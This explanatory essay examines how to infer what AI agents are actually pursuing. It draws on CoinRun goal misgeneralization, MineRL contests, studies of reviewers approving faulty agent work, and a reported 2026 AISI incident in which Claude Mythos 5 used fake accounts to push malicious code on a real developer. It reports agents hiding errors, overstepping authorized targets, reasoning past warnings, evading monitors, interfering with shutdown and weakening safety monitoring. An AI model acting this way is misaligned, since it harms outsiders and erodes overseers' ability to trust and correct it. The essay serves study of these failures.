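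One example is an assistant that installs software and can hide its error messages. A user who sees no error can't tell whether the assistant hid a failed installation or never tried to install anything. If the user takes the absence of errors as a good sign, the assistant learns during training to hide them.

Lang and colleagues also describe a less obvious fault, in which an agent gives up some real performance to make a better impression, for example by filling the screen with unnecessary detail about what it did. They show that whenever this kind of training produces a policy worse than the best available, the policy either makes its results look better than they are, gives up too much performance to impress the judge, or both.

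Removing the reward model would not avoid the problem. *SP3O* (2026) describes a method that trains an agent from people's comparisons of clips without a reward model. The method still uses their preferences to estimate how much better one clip is than another, so it cannot distinguish two clips that look the same to the people comparing them.

### An agent that ran past the coin

The people judging the robot hand rewarded the wrong behavior, but an agent can learn the wrong goal even when every reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this with the platform game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin, which is the only way to score.

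In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It was still good at getting past the obstacles.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with a moved coin. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple program that only moved right, jumping at random, got the coin 55.50% of the time because the coin was often in its path, so the trained agent's score doesn't show that it was looking for the coin. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters and not get stuck. In one level, the trained agent had already passed the coin and kept jumping against the end wall.

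Watching the original levels could not have revealed this, however long someone watched. An observer who wonders whether the agent is seeking the coin or just going right can update their opinion with each video as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(video if it seeks the coin) ÷ P(video if it goes right)

When the coin is at the far right, both goals lead to the same moves. Each video is therefore equally probable under either goal, so even a thousand videos leave the odds unchanged.

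A success is weak evidence of a goal if it could easily happen by accident. Suppose that in a level with a moved coin, a coin-seeking agent would get the coin 95% of the time and an agent that just goes right would get it 55.5% of the time. If the agent misses the coin once, the odds that it just goes right rather than seeks the coin increase by a factor of about nine (44.5% ÷ 5%). If it gets the coin, the odds that it seeks the coin increase by a factor of only 1.7.

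Moving the coin did not show whether the agent had learned to go right or to head for the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues therefore built levels in which the agent could pass through that wall. It did so all 114 times it reached it, which suggests that it had learned to go right.

The researchers also examined the part of the trained program that estimates how many points a situation will lead to. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was there. But they were highest just before the wall, and the agent went through it. Someone predicting the agent's behavior from these estimates would have expected it to stop before the wall.

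Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere in a level.

Armstrong and colleagues used a program that worked out two possible goals from the rewards and from unrewarded exploration of the new levels. It could show a person a typical image for each goal and ask which was right. After that one answer and some further training, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 65.42% when it pursued both goals without an answer. The one human judgment was useful because it concerned a situation where the two goals led to different behavior.

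An agent can also learn to value a step toward its task for its own sake. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent in mazes where it earned points for opening chests, each of which used up a key. During training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When they reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although it needed only half of them. The language model in Arghal and colleagues' grid similarly picked up keys it didn't need.

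### Minecraft tasks without a score

In CoinRun, a program can check whether the agent got the coin. The MineRL BASALT contests of 2021 and 2022 used tasks that are hard to score automatically, set in *Minecraft*, a game in which players explore a landscape and build with blocks. The tasks were to find a cave, build a waterfall and take a picture of it, put two animals of the same kind in a pen, and build a house in the style of a village without harming the village.

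People compared videos of two players attempting the same task from the same starting point. For the waterfall, the 2022 form asked these questions:

- Did each player create a waterfall, and did the video end with the player looking at it?
- Which player moved more efficiently?
- Which chose the better location?
- Which took the better picture?
- Which seemed more human-like?
- Which was better overall, and why?

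The organizers ranked the players with TrueSkill, the rating method that Park and colleagues used for their simulated town. They then rescaled each task's scores so that the tasks counted about equally.

*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that even the best agents in 2021 found caves far less often than people do. The overall winner also won the prize for most human-like agent, which judges chose in a separate comparison.

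The third-place team trained a reward model that predicted the preferred clip more than 80% of the time on every task. Training an agent on the reward model brought no visible improvement, so the team left it out. To save time, they had generated the preferences automatically, always ranking human clips above the agent's and later clips above earlier ones. A model can learn to predict these rankings without learning what makes a good waterfall.

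The 2022 contest produced 3,049 usable comparisons from 65 judges, all of whom had passed a quiz about *Minecraft*. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) gives the scores.

| Player | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Human 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
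| GoUp (first place) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second place) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Organizers' agent, trained to copy people | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| Random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

Both humans scored far above every agent on nearly every task. GoUp came closest on the waterfall task, where it was 0.73 behind the lower-scoring human. The scores measure how players compared with one another, not how often they succeeded. Judges called 28% to 44% of comparisons a draw, depending on the task.

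In *BEDD*, Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) found from the answers to detailed questions that GoUp's agent created waterfalls almost as often as the humans did, but was worse at choosing a location and taking the picture. Checking only for a waterfall would have made the agent look nearly human. In the cave task, it searched sensible areas but struggled to find caves, so much of its play could look purposeful even when it failed.

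Judges could also learn little from the videos about how an agent worked. GoUp's program used trained networks to recognize things like animals and flat ground, then built each house with fixed action sequences the team had written. Someone who saw a finished house might credit the agent with a general ability to build.

### How often reviewers approve faulty work

Current agents can do much more than those in the BASALT contests, and people often review their work after it is finished. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* measured how well people do this with an agent that uses a web browser, in three studies of 12 participants each, all employees of a large technology company.

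In one study, participants gave the agent set tasks and could step in at any time. The final result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to list recipes and 10 of 12 attempts to work out the savings from an aquarium pass. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them reached the correct answer.

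In a more controlled study, participants judged finished answers, half of which were wrong. They had about five minutes for each and could use the web freely. The published averages imply that, when participants saw the agent's ordinary list of steps, they approved 11 of the 24 wrong answers (46%) and 22 of the 24 correct ones (92%).

With so few answers, the 95% interval for the rate of wrong approvals is about 28% to 65%. It would be wider if it accounted for the answers coming from only 12 people. If reviewers in general made mistakes at these rates, and 10% of an agent's answers were wrong, about 5% of the approved answers would still be wrong.

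Experts also miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked the output of an AI system that rates teaching videos. They caught 44% of the errors the researchers had planted and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs.

Mistakes are harder to count when nobody knows the right answer. For *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics assessed 40 data analyses by AI agents, without knowing that agents had produced them. Three people reviewed each analysis, and in 31 of the 40, at least two of the three reviewers found no major error. But reviewers agreed only weakly, scoring 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, so approval depended partly on who reviewed the analysis.

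People also overlook errors in human work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a trial in which 203 scientific reviewers found about a third of ten major errors in a paper. In another trial, 522 reviewers found 2.6 of nine on average, and short training helped only a little. Reviewing agents is therefore hard partly because checking someone else's work is hard in general.

### What helps reviewers

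In the first study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, participants found the agent's ordinary list of steps long and tedious to check and missed errors. So the researchers tried three ways of summarizing the agent's work: a flowchart of the steps, a written summary with statements linked to screenshots, and a checklist of the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made.

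| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Correct answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

People caught the most errors with the checklist, although it took longer, and the fewest with the flowchart, which focused on the agent's process. Those who approved wrong answers often said the process had seemed reasonable. But each summary came with different tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so some of the difference may come from the tasks.

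The researchers then built the checklist into a new display and tested it against the ordinary list of steps, balancing the tasks between the two. Accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%. Participants approved 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display, so all of the improvement came from accepting more correct ones. They caught errors faster with the new display, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But they were also more confident when they approved a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 for the ordinary list.

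The checklist was based on the agent's own account. If that account wrongly listed a requirement as met, the display gave the requirement a green check mark. More information helps little when all of it repeats the agent's mistake, and the researchers suspect that the check marks made people too confident.

A reviewer can avoid this by checking the result directly. In the one failed pizza order, the agent recorded that it had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

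Direct checks take effort, so it matters where a reviewer looks. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this by having an AI model review short financial reports by other AI agents. When the model could look up only one line of a company's accounts, it caught a third of the planted errors. It chose the line with the error 32% of the time, compared with 15% for a random choice. So even one check against the source can help, though human reviewers might choose different lines.

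AI can also help a person find the relevant evidence. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked legal case files against a list of requirements, with or without an AI assistant that cited passages from the files. The assistant raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut their time by 24% to 34%, but did not significantly raise their confidence. Its citations led people to evidence it had not written, a safeguard that is missing when an agent describes its own actions.

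Adding more AI reviewers may help less than expected, because similar models make similar mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes an experiment in which nine AI judges were worth only about two independent votes.

Reviewers can learn more by changing the task, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin. For the aquarium task, a reviewer could copy the website, change the price for a child and run the agent again. If the savings it reported stayed the same, it could not have used the price on the page.

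## Judging intent in AI agents: the UK AI Security Institute case of 2026

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, disclosed that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into software belonging to a real person outside the test. AISI had a record of the model's actions and written reasoning. But it was not yet sure when the model had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). AISI investigated the attack with replay tests, which run the same situation again with some facts changed, and published the results in October.

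### The July incident

The test was a "capture the flag" challenge, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI deliberately gave the model internet access, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic builds into its generally available models were off.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the most serious run. After permitted methods failed, Mythos 5 concluded that the target network got software from GitHub, a code-sharing site, and searched there for related projects. It chose one without properly checking whether it was connected to the test, submitted a change containing malicious code, and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to approve it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment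 failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) classifies this as a supply-chain attack, an attempt to reach a target by tampering with software it uses.

An outside developer examined the code and warned that it was malicious, but the model continued. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model wrote to a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair." The model called the problems an honest mistake, appeared to fix them, and tried to add the malicious code again. The maintainer never approved the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

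In its technical report on the incident, which Simon Willison quotes on his blog, AISI counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs of two challenges. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Anthropic found that Mythos 5's actions came from nine of its 43 runs.

### Possible explanations

The model may have taken the maintainer for a fictional character in the exercise. During the run, it called the people it was attacking "personas", and cyber challenges often contain invented people and websites. In four other incidents, which Anthropic reviewed in September 2026, Claude had a stronger reason for this kind of mistake. The test instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the real internet.

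The model may also have misread its permissions. Axios reports that AISI had not told the models to avoid the internet. Some of the task instructions were also faulty, because they prohibited using the network needed for the intended solution. XenoSpectrum reports that in seven of the ten Mythos 5 runs with these instructions, the model tried to attack that network anyway. This could show disregard for the rule or a correct guess that the rule was a mistake.

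Or the model may have pursued the task regardless of who it might harm. In a separate analysis of its cyber tests, UK AISI found that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat. So models do break rules to finish such tasks, but this doesn't establish why Mythos 5 attacked the maintainer.

These explanations predict different reactions to new information. A model that mistook a real person for a fictional one should stop when it learns the person is real. One that misread its permissions should stop when someone states them clearly. If the model was pursuing the task regardless of both, only practical obstacles should stop it.

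### Replaying the attack

A language model can handle only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task it periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took such a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, edited it, and let the model continue from there for up to 50 turns. Another program generated realistic but fake results for the model's commands, so nothing the model did reached the real internet.

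The original summary described real people as "personas", and the researchers replaced such misleading words in all their experiments. They then added up to 16 clarifications. These stated, for example, that:

- the model was using the live public internet
- the project had turned up only because some of its words matched the theme of the exercise
- the accounts were outside the authorized targets
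- an attack would affect real people.

They tested nine levels, from 0 to 16 clarifications in steps of two, with 25 runs at each level, or 225 runs per model. Using the same edited summaries, they also asked the model directly whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the test.

After about four clarifications on average, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that attacking would be harmful and out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in all 25 runs even with all 16 clarifications in place.

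The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK". In it, they repeated that the accounts belonged to real outsiders, prohibited any attempt to influence them, and told the model to undo what it had already done. Mythos 5 still continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs. The 95% interval for that rate is about 3% to 31%, compared with 86% to 100% without the section, so the prohibition clearly had a large effect.

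Across 225 runs, the ten models continued the attack or only prepared for one in 42% of cases. When they did not continue, they usually did not undo the earlier actions against the maintainer.

In the main comparison of seven models, six often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm a real person. This result depends partly on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, all made by Anthropic, still showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

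### What the replays rule out

The replays weaken the explanation that Mythos 5 attacked because it lacked information. It attacked the maintainer despite having the same facts that led it to answer that the maintainer was a real person.

The model could still have treated the maintainer as fictional while it was working. In one replay, it wrote in its reasoning that a discussion was on public GitHub and that another user there was real, but called the setup "presumably staged". Järviniemi and colleagues checked for this by asking the model questions after every turn in 25 runs that had all 16 clarifications. The longer the attack went on, the more often Mythos 5 answered that the maintainer was simulated.

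The model had found little to justify this change. The researchers had Opus 5 review the commands and results from each run without the model's reasoning. Opus 5 judged that the new evidence counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the 25 runs and supported a link in only one.

The permissions explanation is still partly plausible. Stating that the accounts were outside the authorized targets did not stop the attacks, but prohibiting an attack usually did. The model may respond much more to a direct command than to a fact from which it has to infer the same rule. But the new section also restated the facts and ordered the model to undo the attack, so the replays can't show which part made the difference.

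The edited summary also contradicted itself, because it still listed the attack among the next steps. In some runs, the model may have continued partly because it was following a written plan. The researchers point out that limits on a task usually appear in instructions from a user or developer, not in a summary like this. Testing each part of the new section alone, with the attack removed from the plan, would help separate these influences.

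The prohibition also counts against the simplest version of the third explanation, that the model pursued its task whatever anyone told it, because Mythos 5 stopped in 22 of 25 runs. Another clarification was that nothing in the target network used the maintainer's software, so the attack could not lead to the flag. An agent that cared only about getting the flag, and acted on that information, would have tried something else. The results fit persistence with a plan already under way better than efficient pursuit of the goal.

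### Reasons that favor continuing

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in a form of "motivated reasoning", tending toward whatever conclusion made it acceptable to continue the task instead of following the evidence. This combines two of the explanations. In this account, the model does describe the target as fictional, but it does so because it is pursuing the task, and the description is not a separate mistake that led to the attack.

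Their main evidence is a list of 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited the project's CLAUDE.md file, which gives instructions to an AI coding assistant, as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent planted for the exercise. But many human programmers use such assistants and would have the same file. Like a CoinRun level with the coin in its usual place, the file fits both explanations equally well.

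Other arguments were circular. In about a third of its answers, Mythos 5 reasoned that the exercise had to be solvable, so its designers must control the maintainer. In doing so, it assumed that attacking the maintainer was part of the solution. In 21%, it cited the project's match with the theme of the exercise, although it had found the project by searching for that theme. In 12%, it took the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial, although the year really was 2026.

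Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 also produced more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so the researchers doubt that lack of ability explains them.

This one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it appears. Because the maintainer was real, a model needed bad arguments only to conclude that the maintainer was fictional. A model that expected everyone in a cyber challenge to be fictional would make the same one-sided errors without any influence from the task. The researchers note that models with more invalid arguments also gave fewer truthful answers, so the two measures are not independent.

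The change during the attack is better evidence, since the model's answers became less accurate even though most of the new information pointed to the truth. But the change could also come from a tendency to stay consistent with past actions, whether or not that helped to complete the task. A language model generates each answer from the text before it, so a record full of attacks on someone may make the model more likely to describe that person as a legitimate target.

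Researchers could distinguish these possibilities with a matched challenge that the model can finish only if it treats a person as real, for example by asking them for help that a simulated character could not give. If the model's errors then favored "real", the task would be influencing its conclusions. If it still answered "simulated", it would be more likely to have a fixed expectation about such exercises.

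In many attacks, the model gave no such justification. Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the runs that continued the attack. Anyone relying on this reasoning to find harmful actions would often see no warning, or an argument that the action was harmless. Järviniemi and colleagues report that in a similar incident, Anthropic's monitoring system would probably have missed the behavior because the model argued that its action was harmless.

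The spoken lines in *F.E.A.R.* had a related effect, because the game chose them to match decisions it had already made. Nobody has shown that Mythos 5's reasoning works this way. The researchers acknowledge that both the reasoning and the answers come from the model they are investigating, and that they have no clear way to verify either.

### Newer models and the recognition of tests

To find out how common this behavior was, the researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated cyber challenges. Each challenge started with a summary of failed attempts and named the permitted targets. The researchers recorded how far each model went toward attacking an outsider, from investigating them to trying to deliver malicious code.

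| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
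| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would be difficult, so GPT-5.5 might attack if an easier opportunity arose. The rate for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because the model ran out of room for text before the test ended in 153 of its 200 runs.

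Anthropic's later models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they also mentioned far more often that they might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment evaluation in 45% of its answers. A model can therefore often identify a test when asked, even if it rarely mentions the possibility while working.

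According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI says it cannot rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognized the test. Both could be true, and we can't tell from the attack rates alone how much each contributed.

If the newer models improved because they recognized they were being tested, they might behave worse in real use, where nothing suggests a test. Similarly, the winner of Even and colleagues' open contest may have lost its lead in ordinary play.

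Comparing runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it does not would give only a partial answer, because the model might recognize a test without saying so, and the scenarios in which it voices suspicion may differ in other ways. More realistic scenarios would help. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding assistants would sabotage safety research, using scenarios that models could not reliably distinguish from real deployment, and found no confirmed sabotage.

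Recognizing a simulation can also make a test exaggerate the danger, because a model that treats its targets as artificial may attack more freely than it would in real life. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote that the results of its commands were fabricated. Its attacks still went beyond the permitted targets, but they are weaker evidence of what it would do to a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore left the model out of their main analysis of the replays.

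They nevertheless advise testers not to dismiss bad behavior just because a model states that it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 made such statements while attacking a real person. OpenAI has also found signs that models mistook real work for a simulation in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic.

### The dispute over motives

Some researchers object to explaining AI behavior through human motives at all. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI "scheming" (covertly pursuing goals that a model's developers did not intend) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Summerfield and several co-authors worked at AISI, so this warning and the investigation of Mythos 5 both came from the institute.

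The ape researchers often relied on striking anecdotes. For example, a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and "bird" near a swan. Some people took this as an invented name for the swan, but Washoe could have been signing about the water and then about the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later studied recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and checked what had happened immediately before the apparent sentences. He concluded that much of Nim's signing imitated what the teachers had just signed.

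Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in research on scheming. They criticize it for using isolated examples, lacking control conditions and clear theories, and describing models with words such as "pretend" or "want". They worry that researchers who expect to find scheming may read it into behavior with a simpler cause, such as following an instruction in the prompt. They do not argue that the risk is imaginary.

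One reply is that a single well-documented case can matter even if nobody knows the motive. The July incident showed that a model could run a sustained campaign against a stranger during a test. AISI could tighten its security and monitoring without deciding whether the model had mistaken the maintainer for a character. Anecdotes can therefore be used to show that something can happen, but not how often it happens or why.

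The replays address some of the criticism more directly because they compare many runs under known conditions, include other models and test the effect of changing particular facts. But the researchers still relied heavily on the models' own words. They also classified the outputs with Opus 5, which was one of the models being compared. Human reviewers could check a sample of its classifications without knowing which model or summary they were reading.

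Defenders of motive words can also argue that such words are useful when they lead to correct predictions. "Motivated reasoning" would be a useful term if Mythos 5's errors changed direction when the opposite conclusion helped it finish the task. Without such a test, the term mainly describes a pattern that other explanations also fit. Järviniemi and colleagues think the tendency probably comes from training that rewards completing tasks, but they call their evidence for this relatively indirect.

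Some claims about motive need more evidence than others. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic called the conduct in July "a severe form of dishonesty". The fake accounts and the reassurances about malicious code were deceptive whether the maintainer was real or simulated, and in one replay the model reasoned about how to disguise the code. This supports the claim that the model was concealing something, but showing that it knowingly deceived a real person would also require evidence that it believed the maintainer was real.

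### Apparent resistance to shutdown

An earlier case shows how changing an agent's instructions can rule out a dramatic explanation of its behavior. In 2025, Palisade Research gave AI agents simple math problems and warned them partway through that their computer would soon shut down. Some agents changed or disabled the shutdown program, which could look like a desire to survive.

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) investigated the behavior. They read the reasoning of one such model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that its reasoning focused on finishing the problems. It had been instructed to complete its work, but the instructions did not make clear that a shutdown was more important. The model seemed to treat the shutdown as an obstacle to the task.

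They then rewrote the instructions so that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the work. Gemini and two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, stopped interfering. A model trying to preserve itself would have had the same reason to resist under both sets of instructions, so confusion about priorities explains the change better.

This conclusion applies only to those models in that setting. Palisade later reported in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) that several models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes interfered with shutdown even when explicitly told not to. Unclear instructions therefore can't explain every case, but disobeying a clear instruction doesn't prove that a model wishes to survive. The model may give too much weight to finishing its task.

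A direct instruction also greatly reduced the attacks by Mythos 5, but its situation was less ambiguous. In the shutdown experiment, the agents had to work out which of two demands took priority. In the Mythos 5 replays with all 16 clarifications, the text already excluded the maintainer from the permitted targets and warned of harm to real people, yet the model attacked every time. Confusion about priorities therefore explains Mythos 5's behavior less fully than that of the models Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested.

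Developers cannot always adequately explain their agents' behavior. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring, and said it had no satisfying explanation of why.
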